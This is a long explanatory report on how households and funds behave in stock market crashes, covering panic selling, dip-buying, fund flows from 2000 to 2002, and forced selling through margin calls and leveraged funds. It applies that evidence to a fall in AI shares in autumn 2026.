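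Selling was sometimes the better choice. The median household that sold between May 2007 and February 2009 and stayed out for 15 months avoided a further loss of 17 percent. Those who stayed out for more than about 34 months would have done better to hold on, because they missed so much of the recovery. People who sold after the low of March 2009 generally lost money by selling, because prices rose for years afterwards.

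### Who sells nearly everything

Elkind and colleagues compared each group's share of the crisis-month sellers with its share of all investors. People aged 65 to 69 were 1.4 times as common among the sellers as among all investors, while people in their late twenties were less than half as common. This doesn't fit the popular image of the panic seller as a nervous beginner.

Investors who had described their own knowledge as "excellent" when they opened the account were 2.1 times as common among the sellers as among investors in general. Those who claimed "good" knowledge were 1.5 times as common, and those who admitted to none were 1.25 times as common. (All these ratios look a little high because people who left the question blank rarely sold out.)

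Some of the self-declared experts may have known what they were doing, since selling in September 2008 saved money for a while. Others may have been overconfident. *Overconfidence, financial literacy, and panic selling*, a study of investors in Japan, supports the second explanation. It found that overconfident investors were more likely to panic-sell, even after controlling for their financial knowledge.

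Job and family may matter as much as temperament. People who worked in real estate were 1.9 times as common among the crisis sellers, and self-employed people were 1.7 times as common. Their incomes must have suffered badly in 2008, so some of them probably sold because they needed cash. Investors with several dependents also sold out more often. Elkind and colleagues report that men panic and sell more often than women, but that finding deserves little weight because fewer than 5 percent of the customers had given their sex and the difference in crisis months was not statistically significant.

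Even detailed household data doesn't help much in predicting which households will panic and sell. Elkind and colleagues trained a neural network on each household's age, occupation, holdings and past trades, along with recent market conditions. It identified 69.5 percent of panic sales a month ahead and wrongly flagged 18.5 percent of the other households. Because panic sales are so rare, only about one in 200 flagged households would panic and sell in the following month.

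### Who sells the most

Counting households gives a $5,000 account the same weight as a $5 million one. Among the panic sales that Elkind and colleagues found, 43 percent involved portfolios under $20,000, and fewer than 2 percent involved portfolios over $1 million. But the 696 largest portfolios were worth at least $696 million in total, more than twice as much as the 15,714 smallest, which were worth at most $314 million. The typical panic seller therefore has a small account, but the few large sellers account for a disproportionate share of the money.

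In *Who Sold During the Crash of 2008-9?*, Hoopes, Langetieg and colleagues (2016) measured sales in dollars. American brokers report each taxable sale of shares to the tax authority, and the researchers matched those reports to sellers' ages and incomes. Their final sample contains $6.8 trillion of sales of shares and share funds in 2008 and 2009, dated to the day. They split taxpayers into five income groups with roughly equal total sales, so the bottom group contained 75 percent of taxpayers and the top group only the richest 0.1 percent.

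To measure turmoil they used the VIX, an index of how widely option traders expect the S&P 500 to swing over the next month. They then estimated

log(sales of group g on day t) = β_g × (change in log VIX the day before) + group effect + day effect

The group effect accounts for some groups always selling more than others. The day effect accounts for anything that changes everyone's sales on a given date, such as the late-December deadline for claiming tax losses. After these adjustments, β_g measures how much more strongly a group reacts to turmoil than the comparison group, the bottom 75 percent by income.

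The richest 0.1 percent reacted most. The VIX jumped by about 25 percent on 15 September 2008, the day the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. According to the estimates, a jump of that size raised the top 0.1 percent's sales by 7.9 percent more than the bottom 75 percent's, a difference of about $142 million in a day and $1.7 billion over ten trading days.

The published version, *Who Sells During a Crash?* (2022), includes the $1.7 billion figure in its summary, where it sounds more dramatic than it is. The top 0.1 percent sold about $1.8 billion of shares on a typical day, so an extra $1.7 billion over ten days is an increase of less than a tenth. The figure also leaves out any shares they bought, because tax forms record only sales. To estimate net selling, Hoopes and colleagues used older records from a discount broker that include both sales and purchases. In those records,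 each extra dollar of sales corresponded to a net reduction in shareholdings of about 33 cents. By that ratio, the richest taxpayers took about $570 million more out of shares than the bottom 75 percent did.

The conversion is rough, but a separate check supports it. People who sold more in 2008 or 2009 later received less in dividends, by almost exactly the amount the 33-cent ratio implies. The link between selling and lower dividends was stronger among high earners, so the ratio may understate how much they withdrew.

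Taxpayers over 60 also sold more in turmoil than younger ones, and not just because older people have higher incomes. In general, selling rose with income within each age group and with age within each income group. Sex, marital status, region and mortgage interest made no noticeable difference. Elkind and colleagues found more panic selling among married people, but they looked at one trait at a time, and married investors are probably older and better off than single ones.

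Hoopes and colleagues suggest that rich people may sell more because they watch their portfolios more closely, trust their ability to time the market or have borrowed against their shares. The data can't show which of these reasons matter. The age pattern is easier to understand, because someone aged 65 has few working years left to make up a loss.

Turmoil also seems to increase the amount each seller sells more than the number of people selling. After a jump in the VIX, the average amount sold per seller rose by a small but clearly measurable amount. The number of sellers rose by less, and that increase was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so this evidence doesn't suggest that small investors rushed to sell en masse.

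The biggest gap in this evidence is retirement accounts. Sales inside a 401(k) aren't taxable, so they never appear on the forms.

### Most people stay where they are

Sweden has better records of investors who don't trade. It taxed wealth around the turn of the century, so the national statistics office recorded every resident's shares, funds and bank balances at the end of each year. *Fight or Flight?* (Calvet, Campbell and Sodini, 2009) uses these records for 1999 to 2002. Based on the paper's yearly returns, Swedish shares lost about 69 percent over the three years after 1999. Households' risky holdings, which also included foreign shares and bond funds, fell by about 44 percent.

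Over those years the proportion of households with risky assets rose from 62 to 65 percent. Only 7 percent of the owners left the market, while 20 percent of the households outside it entered. The increase all happened in 2000, before the worst losses. Participation then slipped by 1.5 percentage points in two years, a small change for such a deep fall. *Appendix To "Fight or Flight?"* (2008) puts household withdrawals from equity funds at 3.1 percent of holdings in 2001 and 2.4 percent in 2002.

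The average household did end up with a much smaller part of its financial wealth in risky assets, 45 percent instead of 57. This looks like flight, but falling prices would have had a similar effect if nobody had traded. A household that starts with a risky share w, earns a return r on its risky assets and r_f on its cash, and makes no trades will end the year with a risky share of

w(1 + r) / [w(1 + r) + (1 − w)(1 + r_f)]

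In 2002, the people with the worst losses tended to buy risky assets, partly from people whose investments had done better. A household that started the year with 52.3 percent of its money in risky assets would have seen that share drop to 41.7 percent without trading, if it lost the average 32.1 percent on those assets and earned about 4 percent on its cash. Calvet and colleagues estimate that such a household typically bought enough to raise the share by 2.4 percentage points. If it had lost 55 percent on its risky assets instead, the share would have fallen by 20 points, and the household would typically have added back about 7 by buying.

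The Swedish records are yearly snapshots, so they can miss short panics. They would not show that someone sold everything after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and bought it back in November. This matters because in the American broker's data, about 40 percent of panic sales were followed by a return to the market within five months. The Swedish records also exclude retirement accounts. They are good evidence that few people left the market for long, but weaker evidence that few sold in a panic.

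Investors may stay calm partly because they dislike admitting losses. They tend to sell shares that have gained and keep those that have lost, a habit economists call the disposition effect. Swedish households were much more likely to sell all their individual shares if those shares had done well, but they were slightly more likely to leave funds after bad results. Hoopes and colleagues similarly found that Americans' sales of funds reacted more to turmoil than their sales of individual shares did.

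One explanation is that investors can blame the manager when a fund disappoints, but have only their own judgement to blame for a disappointing share. It's not clear that this applies to index funds, which hold a fixed list of companies and have no stock-picker to blame.

### Investors lose confidence but rarely trade on it

People who stay in the market during a crash may not be calm. In *Inside the Mind of a Stock Market Crash* (2020), Stefano Giglio, Matteo Maggiori, Johannes Stroebel and Stephen Utkus surveyed clients of the fund company Vanguard in mid-February 2020, when shares were near their peak; on 11 and 12 March, after a fall of more than 20 percent; and in mid-April, after a partial recovery. They also had records of each client's trades.

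Between February and March, the average client's expected return on shares over the next year fell from about 6 percent to about 1 percent. Expectations for the next ten years hardly changed and if anything improved. The clients who had been most optimistic in February lowered their expectations most and sold the most, while the most pessimistic largely left their portfolios alone.

Beliefs in general have a weak effect on what people own. In *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2021) found that a change in a client's beliefs doesn't predict when they will trade, but does affect the direction and size of any trade they make. Clients who expected a return one percentage point higher than others did held only about 0.7 percentage points more of their portfolio in shares.

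A standard textbook formula implies a far larger response. In that formula

portion in shares = expected return above cash / (risk aversion × variance of returns)

An investor with a risk aversion of 4 who faces annual volatility of 20 percent should change the portion of their portfolio in shares by 1/(4 × 0.04), or 6.25 percentage points, for each point of change in expected return. A 5-point drop in expected returns, as in March 2020, should have cut the portion the average client held in shares by 31 percentage points. At the rate the researchers observed, the same drop would cut it by 3.5 points.

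A later crash suggests that investors' long-run outlook won't always hold steady as it did in 2020. *Investor Beliefs and Expectation Formation*, a 2025 review by Giglio and co-authors, reports that after the American tariff announcement of April 2025, Vanguard clients expected a negative return over the next year for the first time since the survey began in 2017. Unlike in 2020, they also lowered their ten-year forecasts.

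An AI-expectations shock may resemble 2025 more than 2020 in this respect. In 2020, investors could expect the pandemic to pass, but doubts about whether AI will ever earn enough to justify its cost concern the distant profits that long-run forecasts describe. If those forecasts fall, investors have less reason to keep their shares, though the weak link between beliefs and trades suggests that most people would still do nothing for a while.

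Vanguard's clients are probably less prone to panic selling than most investors, since the company is known for low-cost index funds and for advising people to hold them. Vanguard also supplied the data and survey services, and Utkus used to work there.

### Fear

Investors may sell in a crash because they expect shares to do badly or because they have become too poor to take the risk. Fear can also lead them to sell by making the risk feel worse, even when the odds and their wealth haven't changed.

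Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2018), in *Time varying risk aversion*, tested these explanations on clients of an Italian bank, whom they surveyed before and after the 2008 crisis. One of their measures was the certainty equivalent, the smallest sure payment a person would accept in place of a gamble. Someone who would take no less than €4,000 in place of an even chance of €10,000 or nothing has a certainty equivalent of €4,000. If that person would later accept €3,000, they have become more averse to risk.

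The clients became much more averse to risk after the crisis, on this kind of measure and in how they described themselves, and the affected clients sold more shares. Loss of wealth doesn't seem to explain the change. In a 2015 draft, Guiso and colleagues reported that even clients who had lost no money, and whose lifetime income probably hadn't suffered, had become more cautious.

To test whether fear alone could make people more averse to risk, the researchers showed some students a five-minute torture scene from the horror film *Hostel*. These students' certainty equivalent, the guaranteed sum they would accept instead of a gamble, was 27 percent lower than that of students who hadn't watched it, according to Advisor.ca. Someone who would otherwise have wanted €4,000 would take about €2,900. The film contained no information about shares or the economy, so the students can't have reacted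 to anything relevant they learned from it.

The experiment makes fear a plausible cause of selling but doesn't prove it. Students deciding minutes after a gruesome film are in a different position from savers living through an 18-month crisis. Economists at the University of Pennsylvania explain the same result through memory, with the film calling up earlier bad experiences. The Italian evidence counts against lost wealth and lower expected income as explanations, but it less clearly rules out a change in how likely the clients thought another crash was.

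Arvid Hoffmann, Thomas Post and Joost Pennings matched monthly surveys of a Dutch broker's clients with their trades in 2008 and 2009. According to Hoopes and colleagues' summary, these investors temporarily became less willing to take risks, and expected lower returns and more danger, but did not make their portfolios any safer. They seem to have been about as worried as the Italians but didn't sell, which doesn't fit the fear account well.

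One likely reason is that the Dutch clients had chosen to trade for themselves, while the Italians were customers of an ordinary bank. But this can't fully explain the difference, because a survey of online brokerage customers in Britain found that their risk-taking changed along with their perceptions during the same crisis. These groups are too small and unusual to support conclusions about national temperament.

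Market falls can harm people's health even when nobody sells. *Worrying about the Stock Market* (2016), by Joseph Engelberg and Christopher Parsons, compared daily share returns with admissions to every hospital in California from 1983 to 2011. Admissions rose when shares fell, especially for anxiety, panic disorder and depression, where the rise came on the same day. A fall of about 1.5 percent in share prices was followed by roughly 0.2 percent more admissions over the next two days.

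The increase is tiny for any one hospital, but daily falls of that size are common. The speed of the psychological response suggests that people were reacting to the news itself, since it takes longer than a day to run short of money. The hospital records don't show which patients owned shares, and some may have feared for their jobs.

Fear seems to be widespread in crashes, but selling out is rare. To sell, a frightened investor has to log in, accept the loss and decide where to put the money. Workers who contribute to a default retirement fund from their pay keep buying without making any decision. Rich and older investors have more reason to check their accounts and more to sell, so selling can be heavy in dollar terms even in a month when few people sell.

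### Phone traders and concentrated AI holdings

These findings are less certain to apply to someone who trades on a phone and holds three or four AI shares. The American broker's records end in 2015, when trading apps were new and most brokers still charged for every trade.

Elkind and colleagues did find, though, that panic sales were more likely among households that kept more of their portfolio in options or more often bought and sold within the same day. Both habits are common among app traders. As a check, Hoopes and colleagues also looked at a discount broker's customers who traded in the early and mid-1990s. Those customers' sales reacted four to five times as strongly to jumps in the VIX as those of taxpayers in general. Quick reactions evidently don't require a smartphone, and people who like to trade may choose the brokers that make it easiest.

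Suppose that app traders are also five times as likely to sell out as the households in the American broker's data. About 1.5 percent of them would then make a panic sale in a month as bad as October 2008. This is a guess, because the ratio comes from a different kind of selling, but it suggests that most investors could stay in the market even in a group more prone to panic.

The direct evidence on phones mostly concerns buying. Ankit Kalda and co-authors compared trades that the same German investors made on phones and on other devices. On their phones, people bought riskier shares and were more inclined to chase recent winners. This suggests that phones may do much of their harm before a crash, by leading people to buy shares that have just risen sharply.

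The economist Ivo Welch found that Robinhood's clients added to their holdings during the crash of March 2020. That is encouraging, but the market recovered fast, so buyers soon profited. But in November 2026, Robinhood's clients switched from heavy buying to heavy selling within a day.

Holding shares in only a few companies could make an investor either more or less likely to sell in a crash. In Sweden, poorly diversified households were slightly more likely than others to leave the market. But wealthy people with diversified portfolios were more willing to sell their losing shares, which implies that people with only a few shares are less willing to do so. The households that lost most also tended to buy more. Someone with half their savings in one chipmaker may therefore be more likely to hold on throughout the fall than to panic, which could lose them more money.

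The usual definition of a panic sale also excludes some people who panic and sell AI shares. Suppose a household owns only shares in a small data-centre company, and sells them all after the price falls by 55 percent in a month. Its sales come to 45 percent of the opening value, below the 50 percent threshold, so it doesn't count as a panic seller. A fall that large was very unlikely for a diversified portfolio in 2008, but CoreWeave and Nebius both fell by half or more in autumn 2026.

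Brokers could settle much of this question by counting the accounts that went from mostly AI shares to mostly cash between 6 October and 20 November 2026. The flow figures from Robinhood and Vanda are in dollars, so they don't show whether a large net sale came from many small investors giving up or a few big ones reducing their holdings.

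## How long do people keep buying falling shares, and when do they give up?

In both 2000 and 2001, Americans put more money into share funds than they took out, although technology shares were falling for most of that time. They became steady net sellers only in June 2002, more than two years after the dot-com peak and four months before the market reached its low. Their monthly buying returned to boom-time levels in January 2004, after prices had risen more than 40 percent.

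People disagree about the effects of persistent dip-buying. Some think it steadies the market, because dip-buyers have cash ready when institutions want to sell. Others think dip-buyers have learned from a run of quick recoveries that falls don't last, and will lose heavily in a slow decline. Both could be right, since dip-buyers could steady the market and still lose heavily themselves.

### Who buys when institutions sell

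The evidence that dip-buyers steady the market comes mostly from 2020. In *The Wisdom of the Robinhood Crowd*, Welch (2020) used counts of how many Robinhood clients held each share, which a website copied from the broker's public data feed about hourly. As the S&P 500 fell by a third, the number of holdings rose in two waves. The first came within a day of a large drop, presumably from clients with cash already in their accounts. The second came four to five days after the drop, about as long as a bank transfer takes, so some clients were probably depositing new money to buy.

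Falling prices explain only a little of this buying. Welch estimates that the delayed wave raised the number of holdings by about 3 percent over the whole crash. Robinhood was growing so quickly that holdings rose by that much in a single day at the end of March. A client with one share also counts the same as a client with a thousand. At an estimated $2,000 per account, Robinhood's 13 million clients would have held $26 billion, roughly 0.1 percent of the value of all US shares.

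Robinhood's clients also bought after large rises. After a share rose or fell about 20 percent in a day, the number of clients holding it went up the next day in about three cases out of five. Some apparent dip-buying may just be people buying a share because they noticed it in the news.

Small investors can still make trading easier for everyone else. In *Flattening the Illiquidity Curve* (2021), Gideon Ozik, Ronnie Sadka and Siyi Shen found that illiquidity rose sharply in spring 2020, but that retail trading reduced the rise by roughly 40 percent. Illiquidity is roughly how far a price moves when someone trades a given amount. American states issued stay-at-home advice on different dates, which helped the researchers separate the effect of retail trading from that of other events.

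This result may not apply to a fall in AI shares. Lockdown gave people free time to trade, and Boston College's *Lockdown investors* reports that the number of Robinhood accounts holding shares rose 14.3 percent in the first week of lockdown. Retail trading also helped less with shares that the media covered heavily, and Nvidia was in the headlines for much of autumn 2026.

Whether the buyers gain depends a lot on why institutions are selling. In *Do Institutional Investors Stabilize Equity Markets in Crisis Periods?* (2025), Simon Glossner and co-authors found that institutions cut their total holdings of shares in the 2020 crash, which pushed prices down only briefly. Institutions also moved money into companies better able to withstand the pandemic, and those trades had a lasting effect on prices. Individual investors bought the shares that institutions were selling, both during the crash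 and afterwards.

Someone who buys shares from a fund that is short of cash will probably get a bargain. But if the fund is selling because it now expects AI suppliers to earn less, the buyer may be paying too much even after a steep fall.

People who bought shares during the tariff scare of April 2025 were soon in profit. On 3 April, the day after the tariff announcement, the S&P 500 fell nearly 5 percent. JPMorgan analysts estimated that individuals bought a net $4.7 billion of shares that day, the most in a decade. The index fell almost another 8 percent over the next three trading days. President Trump then paused most of the tariffs, and by the end of June the index was about 15 percent above its 3 April close. The sellers had been reacting to a policy that one person could reverse, which isn't true of weak demand for AI.

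In March 2000, individuals also bought the technology shares that institutions were selling, and the shares kept falling for two and a half years. *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?*, by John Griffin and co-authors, found that institutions had made 63.6 percent of active purchases of technology shares during the boom, and individuals had made the rest, partly through funds. When prices began to fall, institutions sold heavily and individuals bought faster than before, especially clients of discount brokers.

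Retail investors made a similar bet when they bought a net $1.86 billion of Nvidia shares in the five trading days to 12 November 2026 (EconoTimes, *Retail Investors Net Bought $1.86 Billion in Nvidia Over Five Sessions*, 2026). It's too early to say whether their bet will turn out like 2000 or like 2020.

### Fund flows from 2000 to 2002

A fund's net flow is the money investors put in minus the money they take out. The table shows net flows for American share funds. The 2000 figures come from the Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade association, the 2001 figures from Reid, Millar and Sevigny, and the 2002 figures from *Mutual Fund Industry Developments in 2002* (Reid and Kimball, 2003). The percentages of assets use the average of each year's opening and closing assets, and the S&P 500 returns include dividends.

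| Year | Net flow | Percentage of assets | S&P 500 return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | +$309 billion | +7.7% | −9% |
| 2001 | +$32 billion | +0.9% | −12% |
| 2002 | −$27 billion | −0.9% | −22% |

Investors put a record amount into stock funds in 2000, even though the Nasdaq Composite fell about 40 percent that year. They added $100 billion in January and February alone, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Cash Flows Into Stock Funds Surged in January* (2004), and more than $200 billion over the other ten months, most of it after technology shares had peaked. Net inflows fell sharply in 2001 but stayed slightly positive for the year, even though investors withdrew almost $30 billion in September after the terrorist attacks.

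Investors put $65 billion into funds holding American shares between January and May 2002, after shares had rebounded from their September 2001 lows. Accounting scandals and lower profit forecasts followed, and the S&P 500 lost 16 percent over June and July. Investors withdrew $90 billion from the same funds between June and December.

The worst month was July 2002, when investors withdrew a net $52.6 billion from share funds, according to ThinkAdvisor (2002). Reid and Kimball calculate that July's outflow from funds holding American shares was three times what investors' behaviour in the 1990s would have predicted. If fund investors gave up in any one month, it was this one, 28 months after the peak. Many of them sold within three months of the low.

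Even July's outflow was less than 2 percent of the money in share funds. Over the year, investors' purchases fell 8 percent and their withdrawals fell 4 percent, so the net outflow came from people buying less rather than a rush to sell. Reid and Kimball, who were writing for a trade body that would like its customers to look calm, stress how "measured" the response was. Their figures support that description of the scale of the withdrawals.

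In early 2002, investors mostly bought the funds that had fallen least, so little of their buying was dip-buying in the strict sense. Until May, the fifth of funds with the best results since the start of the bear market took in new money worth 4 percent of their assets each month, while the worst fifth had net outflows of 1.3 percent a month. After May, inflows to the best funds dropped to 0.3 percent a month.

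People also kept saving. Bond funds took in a record $140 billion in 2002, and households added to their bank deposits. The number of households that owned any mutual fund fell from 56 million to 54 million, the first decline in more than two decades.

Investors took $54 billion out of share funds held outside retirement accounts in 2002, according to the Investment Company Institute. The total outflow was only $27 billion, so retirement savers must have added about $27 billion. Many of them were buying automatically with each pay cheque. Even more Americans do so now, which makes buying steadier than it was in 2002, as long as people keep their jobs.

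### What a lifetime of returns teaches

The S&P 500 had only two losing years between 2010 and 2024, according to Westmount Fundamentals' *Stock Market Returns by Year* (2026). It gained more than 25 percent in each of the years that followed them, 2019 and 2023. Someone who started investing in that period could reasonably conclude that buying after a fall works.

Malmendier and Nagel (2011), in *Depression Babies*, tested whether people learn from markets in this way. They used American household surveys from 1960 to 2007 and summarised each person's experience as a weighted average of the share returns, after inflation, over that person's life. The weight on the return k years ago is

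(age − k)^λ / [sum of (age − j)^λ over all past years j = 1, …, age − 1]

If λ is zero, every year of life counts equally. A higher λ gives recent years more weight. Malmendier and Nagel's estimates of λ from the surveys mostly lay between 1 and 2. With λ at 1.5, a crash that a 50-year-old lived through at 20 still has about a quarter of the weight of last year's return.

People who had lived through poor stock market returns were less willing to take financial risks and less likely to own any shares. Those who did own shares kept a smaller part of their savings in them and were more pessimistic about future returns. Malmendier and Nagel controlled for age, income, other household characteristics and the year of the survey, so they were comparing people who faced the same market but had lived through different past returns. These findings help explain why young Americans were wary of shares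 in the early 1980s, after the poor returns of the 1970s, and keen on them by the late 1990s.

The table applies a simplified version of the formula to three people who put $10,000 into the S&P 500 in different years. It sets λ at 1, ignores inflation and counts from the first year of investing rather than from birth, which exaggerates the differences. After five years, the latest return has a weight of 5, the one before it 4, and so on. The last row shows the result if the three years after 2024 had repeated the returns of 2000 to 2002.

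| | Began in 1998 | Began in 2010 | Began in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value after five years | $9,700 | $20,400 | $19,600 |
| Weighted average return after five years | −7.6% | 17.5% | 16.6% |
| Weighted average at the end of 2024 | 12.6% | 15.4% | 16.6% |
| Weighted average after a repeat of 2000–02 | 7.5% | 6.4% | −1.8% |

After five years of investing, someone who started in 1998 and someone who started in 2010 would have had very different ideas of how shares behave. By the end of 2024 most of that gap had closed, because the long boom had given the earlier starter many good years too. So older investors, as well as young ones, have learned to expect recoveries.

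In the last row, three bad years would turn the newest investor from the most optimistic of the three into the most pessimistic, because that investor has so few good years to offset the bad ones. This goes against the idea that inexperienced investors will keep buying all the way down.

Professional fund managers behaved much like this in the technology bubble. Robin Greenwood and Stefan Nagel's *Inexperienced Investors and Bubbles* (2009) used managers' ages to measure experience. Near the peak, younger managers held more technology shares than older managers of similar funds. They had bought more as prices rose, and they sold as prices fell. Older managers didn't chase the trend. Savers made matters worse by putting large sums into the younger managers' funds shortly before the peak.

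Age is an imperfect measure of experience, because young managers may also gamble to make a reputation. Still, a manager who started work at 22 in 2001 would be about 47 now, so many of today's fund managers have never managed money through a three-year fall.

Economic experience doesn't affect everyone's investing in the same way. Cordes and Dierkes (2017), in *About depression babies and red diaper babies*, found that West Germans who had lived through stronger economic growth were more likely to own shares, but found no such link among people raised in communist East Germany. People who never expected to gain from the market may learn less from a fall in share prices. It's also hard to rule out other differences between generations, such as what their parents or schools taught them about money.

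### Why a slow fall does more harm

A portfolio that has lost half its value needs about ten years to recover at a steady return of 7 percent a year, and a household's circumstances can change a lot in that time.

Suppose a worker owns 100 shares at $100 each, loses their job and needs $3,000 for rent and food. Before a crash, they would have to sell 30 shares. If the price has halved, they have to sell 60. When the price returns to $100, their remaining shares are worth $4,000, instead of the $7,000 they would have had if they had sold before the crash.

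The longer a fall lasts, the more households have to sell their shares to meet an emergency. If 1 percent of the households still holding shares had to sell each month, about 6 percent would have sold in the six months between the peak of February 2020 and the full recovery, and about 58 percent in the 87 months the S&P 500 took to fall and recover after March 2000. The 1 percent rate is only an illustration, and the real rate would rise in a recession, when more people lose their jobs.

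Share ownership has grown among the people most likely to need the money. The Economist's *Rich and retail investors keep pouring cash into stocks* notes that 17 percent of the poorest fifth of American households held shares in 2022, up from 3 percent in 1989. Their holdings are small, but few have much else to fall back on.

For people who can wait, a slow decline can be the better time to buy. Suppose an investor with $6,000 to spare puts $1,000 into an index fund when it has fallen 10 percent from its peak, and another $1,000 each time it falls 10 percent from their last purchase. In a 34 percent fall, like that of 2020, they would buy three times and be down 18 percent at the low. In a 49 percent fall, like that of 2000 to 2002, they would buy six times, run out of cash and be down 25 percent at the low. Once the index returned to its old peak, their gain would be 47 percent after the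 deeper fall and 24 percent after the shallower one.

But even investors in the whole market would have waited nearly five years after the low for the 47 percent gain. Technology investors waited far longer. The Nasdaq Composite didn't regain its March 2000 peak until 2015. Shares in Cisco, which sold much of the equipment for the early internet, peaked at about $80. Someone who bought them after they had halved to $40 saw them drop below $9 in 2002 and, excluding dividends, didn't break even until 2018. Cisco was profitable for most of that time. So the warning about dip-buyers applies much more to people who buy a few AI shares, or who may need their money soon, than to a young worker with a broad fund.

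### How to recognise a lasting withdrawal

American investors did give up on share funds in the 1970s, but the heaviest withdrawals came years after the market's low. According to Reid and Kimball's figures, money left the funds every year from 1971 to 1981. In 1974, when the market hit its low, the outflow was only 3.5 percent of assets. From 1976 to 1979 it was 10 to 12 percent a year, a total of more than a third of the money in the funds. Share prices had regained much of their loss by then, though inflation had reduced their real value. Some people may have been waiting to get their money back before they left.

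By comparison, investors only paused in 2002. They returned to share funds in 2003, and those funds' portion of all fund assets rose from 42 to 50 percent that year, partly because share prices rose, according to the Investment Company Institute. In January 2004, investors put $43.8 billion into share funds, the third-largest monthly inflow until then. Louis Harvey, president of the consulting firm Dalbar, told ThinkAdvisor that advisers had been showing clients the previous year's returns.

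The clearest sign of a lasting withdrawal would be money that keeps leaving share funds for a year or more, even after prices start to rise. An outflow of 1 percent of assets in a year would match 2002, while 5 or 10 percent would look more like the 1970s. It would help confirm the withdrawal if workers were also cutting their retirement contributions or directing them into bonds and cash, and if fewer households owned any shares.

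Anyone making this comparison now has to count exchange-traded funds (funds whose own shares trade on an exchange) together with traditional mutual funds. Investors have been moving from mutual funds to exchange-traded funds for years, so an outflow from mutual funds alone can look like investors leaving the stock market when they have only switched to another type of fund.

People who have left for good can go unnoticed in even complete totals, because newcomers may replace them. At the American broker that Elkind and colleagues studied, after about three in ten panic sales the investor had still not returned by the end of 2015, long after the market had recovered. Only records that follow the same households over time can show whether people come back.

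Investors' behavior in the first months of a decline is weak evidence of whether they will keep buying or give up. In the dot-com crash, steady net selling began 27 months after the peak. The same interval from October 2026 would end in January 2029.

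## Which investors are forced to sell, and how does that deepen a fall?

On 5 November 2026, individual investors sold a net $151 million of individual American shares. Funds that aim for a fixed multiple of the market's daily return had to sell about $57 billion, more than on any other day since the data begin in 2007, according to Morgan Stanley estimates reported by the Chinese financial news site 金融界. To keep to that multiple, these funds have to sell after a fall, whatever their managers think about AI.

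Borrowers, hedge funds and mutual funds can also be forced to sell when prices are already falling. Their sales lower prices further, which may force others to sell too.

### Margin loans

A margin loan is money that a broker lends to a client against the client's shares. Suppose an investor owns $100,000 of shares and owes the broker $50,000. American rules require the investor's own stake to stay at or above 25 percent of the shares' value. If the shares are worth V, they hit that minimum when

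(V − 50,000) / V = 0.25

which gives V = $66,667. So once the shares have fallen by a third, the broker demands cash, which is known as a margin call.

If the shares drop to $60,000, the investor's stake is only $10,000, or about 17 percent. Adding $5,000 in cash would bring it back to 25 percent. An investor without the cash has to sell $20,000 of shares, four times the missing amount, and use the proceeds to repay part of the loan. That leaves $40,000 of shares, of which the $10,000 stake is 25 percent.

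Brokers can set a higher minimum than the rules require, and they may raise it when prices become volatile. With a minimum of 40 percent, the same investor would face a margin call after just a 17 percent fall.

In autumn 2026, the risk of a forced sale depended heavily on what people had bought with borrowed money. Someone who borrowed half the cost of an S&P 500 fund at the October peak still had a stake of about 43 percent of the fund's value on 20 November. Someone who bought Nvidia on the same terms would have hit the 25 percent minimum that week, and by Friday's close the stake would have been below 5 percent. If the broker sold most of the shares that afternoon, the client missed most of Monday's 31.5 percent rebound.

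### Funds that multiply daily returns

Call a leveraged fund's assets A, its multiple L and the day's return r. It starts the day with exposure of L × A. By the close, its exposure has become L × A × (1 + r) and its assets have become A × (1 + L × r). To restore the multiple for the next day, it must trade

A × L × (L − 1) × r

with a negative result meaning a sale. Take a twofold fund with $10 billion and a 5 percent fall. Its exposure drops from $20 billion to $19 billion, but its assets drop from $10 billion to $9 billion. It now needs only $18 billion of exposure, so it sells $1 billion.

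| Type of fund, with $10 billion | L × (L − 1) | Sale after a 5 percent fall |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary index fund (L = 1) | 0 | None |
| Twofold (L = 2) | 2 | $1 billion |
| Threefold (L = 3) | 6 | $3 billion |
| Inverse (L = −1) | 2 | $1 billion |
| Twofold inverse (L = −2) | 6 | $3 billion |

Inverse funds, which gain when prices fall, also sell. The fall increases their assets, so they need a bigger bet against the market. After a rise, all four kinds of leveraged or inverse fund have to buy, so they also add to rebounds like that of 23 November.

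New money can offset the sales. An inflow of $500 million after the fall would raise the twofold fund's target exposure by $1 billion, so it wouldn't have to sell anything. This may happen quite often, because customers of leveraged funds like to buy dips. *Why Did Investors Keep Pumping Money Into a Flailing ETF?* (Ptak, 2026) describes investors who bought while their fund was losing money.

Morgan Stanley's estimate that these funds needed to sell $57 billion gives a rough idea of how large they had become. They would have had about $520 billion in net assets if all the selling came from twofold funds tracking shares that fell 5.5 percent, as the Nasdaq Composite did, or about $95 billion if it all came from threefold funds tracking shares that fell 10 percent. The true figure is probably between the two. Inflows may have reduced the amount the funds actually sold.

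The funds do most of this trading shortly before the close. Baltussen, Da and colleagues (2021), in *Hedging Demand and Market Intraday Momentum*, studied more than 60 futures markets between 1974 and 2020. They found that prices in the last half hour tended to keep moving in the same direction as earlier in the day, and linked this to leveraged funds and option dealers. The effect reversed over the following days, so forced selling near the close probably hurts someone who has to sell that afternoon more than someone who can wait a week.

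### Risk limits, withdrawals and option hedges

Hedge funds are lightly regulated funds for institutions and rich clients, and they can borrow. Many limit how much they could lose on a bad day. A fund willing to lose $10 million on a day when shares fall by two standard deviations can hold $500 million of shares if one standard deviation is 1 percent a day. If the standard deviation doubles to 2 percent, the fund can hold only $250 million, so it has to sell half its shares even if their price has barely changed.

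Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund leverage hits five-year low amid AI selloff* reports that the VIX, the index of expected swings in the S&P 500, climbed to nearly 36 in the week ending 20 November, its highest level in 19 months. Funds that use computers to follow price trends had sold an estimated $57 billion of shares over the previous month. The leveraged funds' sales on 5 November came to the same figure by coincidence. Clients pay the managers of trend-following funds to follow the computer, even though the managers may be free to override it.

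A mutual fund rarely borrows much, but it has to pay clients who leave. If a $1 billion fund keeps 3 percent in cash and clients withdraw 5 percent, it can pay $30 million from cash but must sell shares to raise the other $20 million. The departing clients receive that day's price, but the fund may get less when it sells. The remaining clients bear that loss, which gives everyone a reason to leave early. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warned in November that withdrawals and rising leverage could expose funds with too few assets they can sell quickly.

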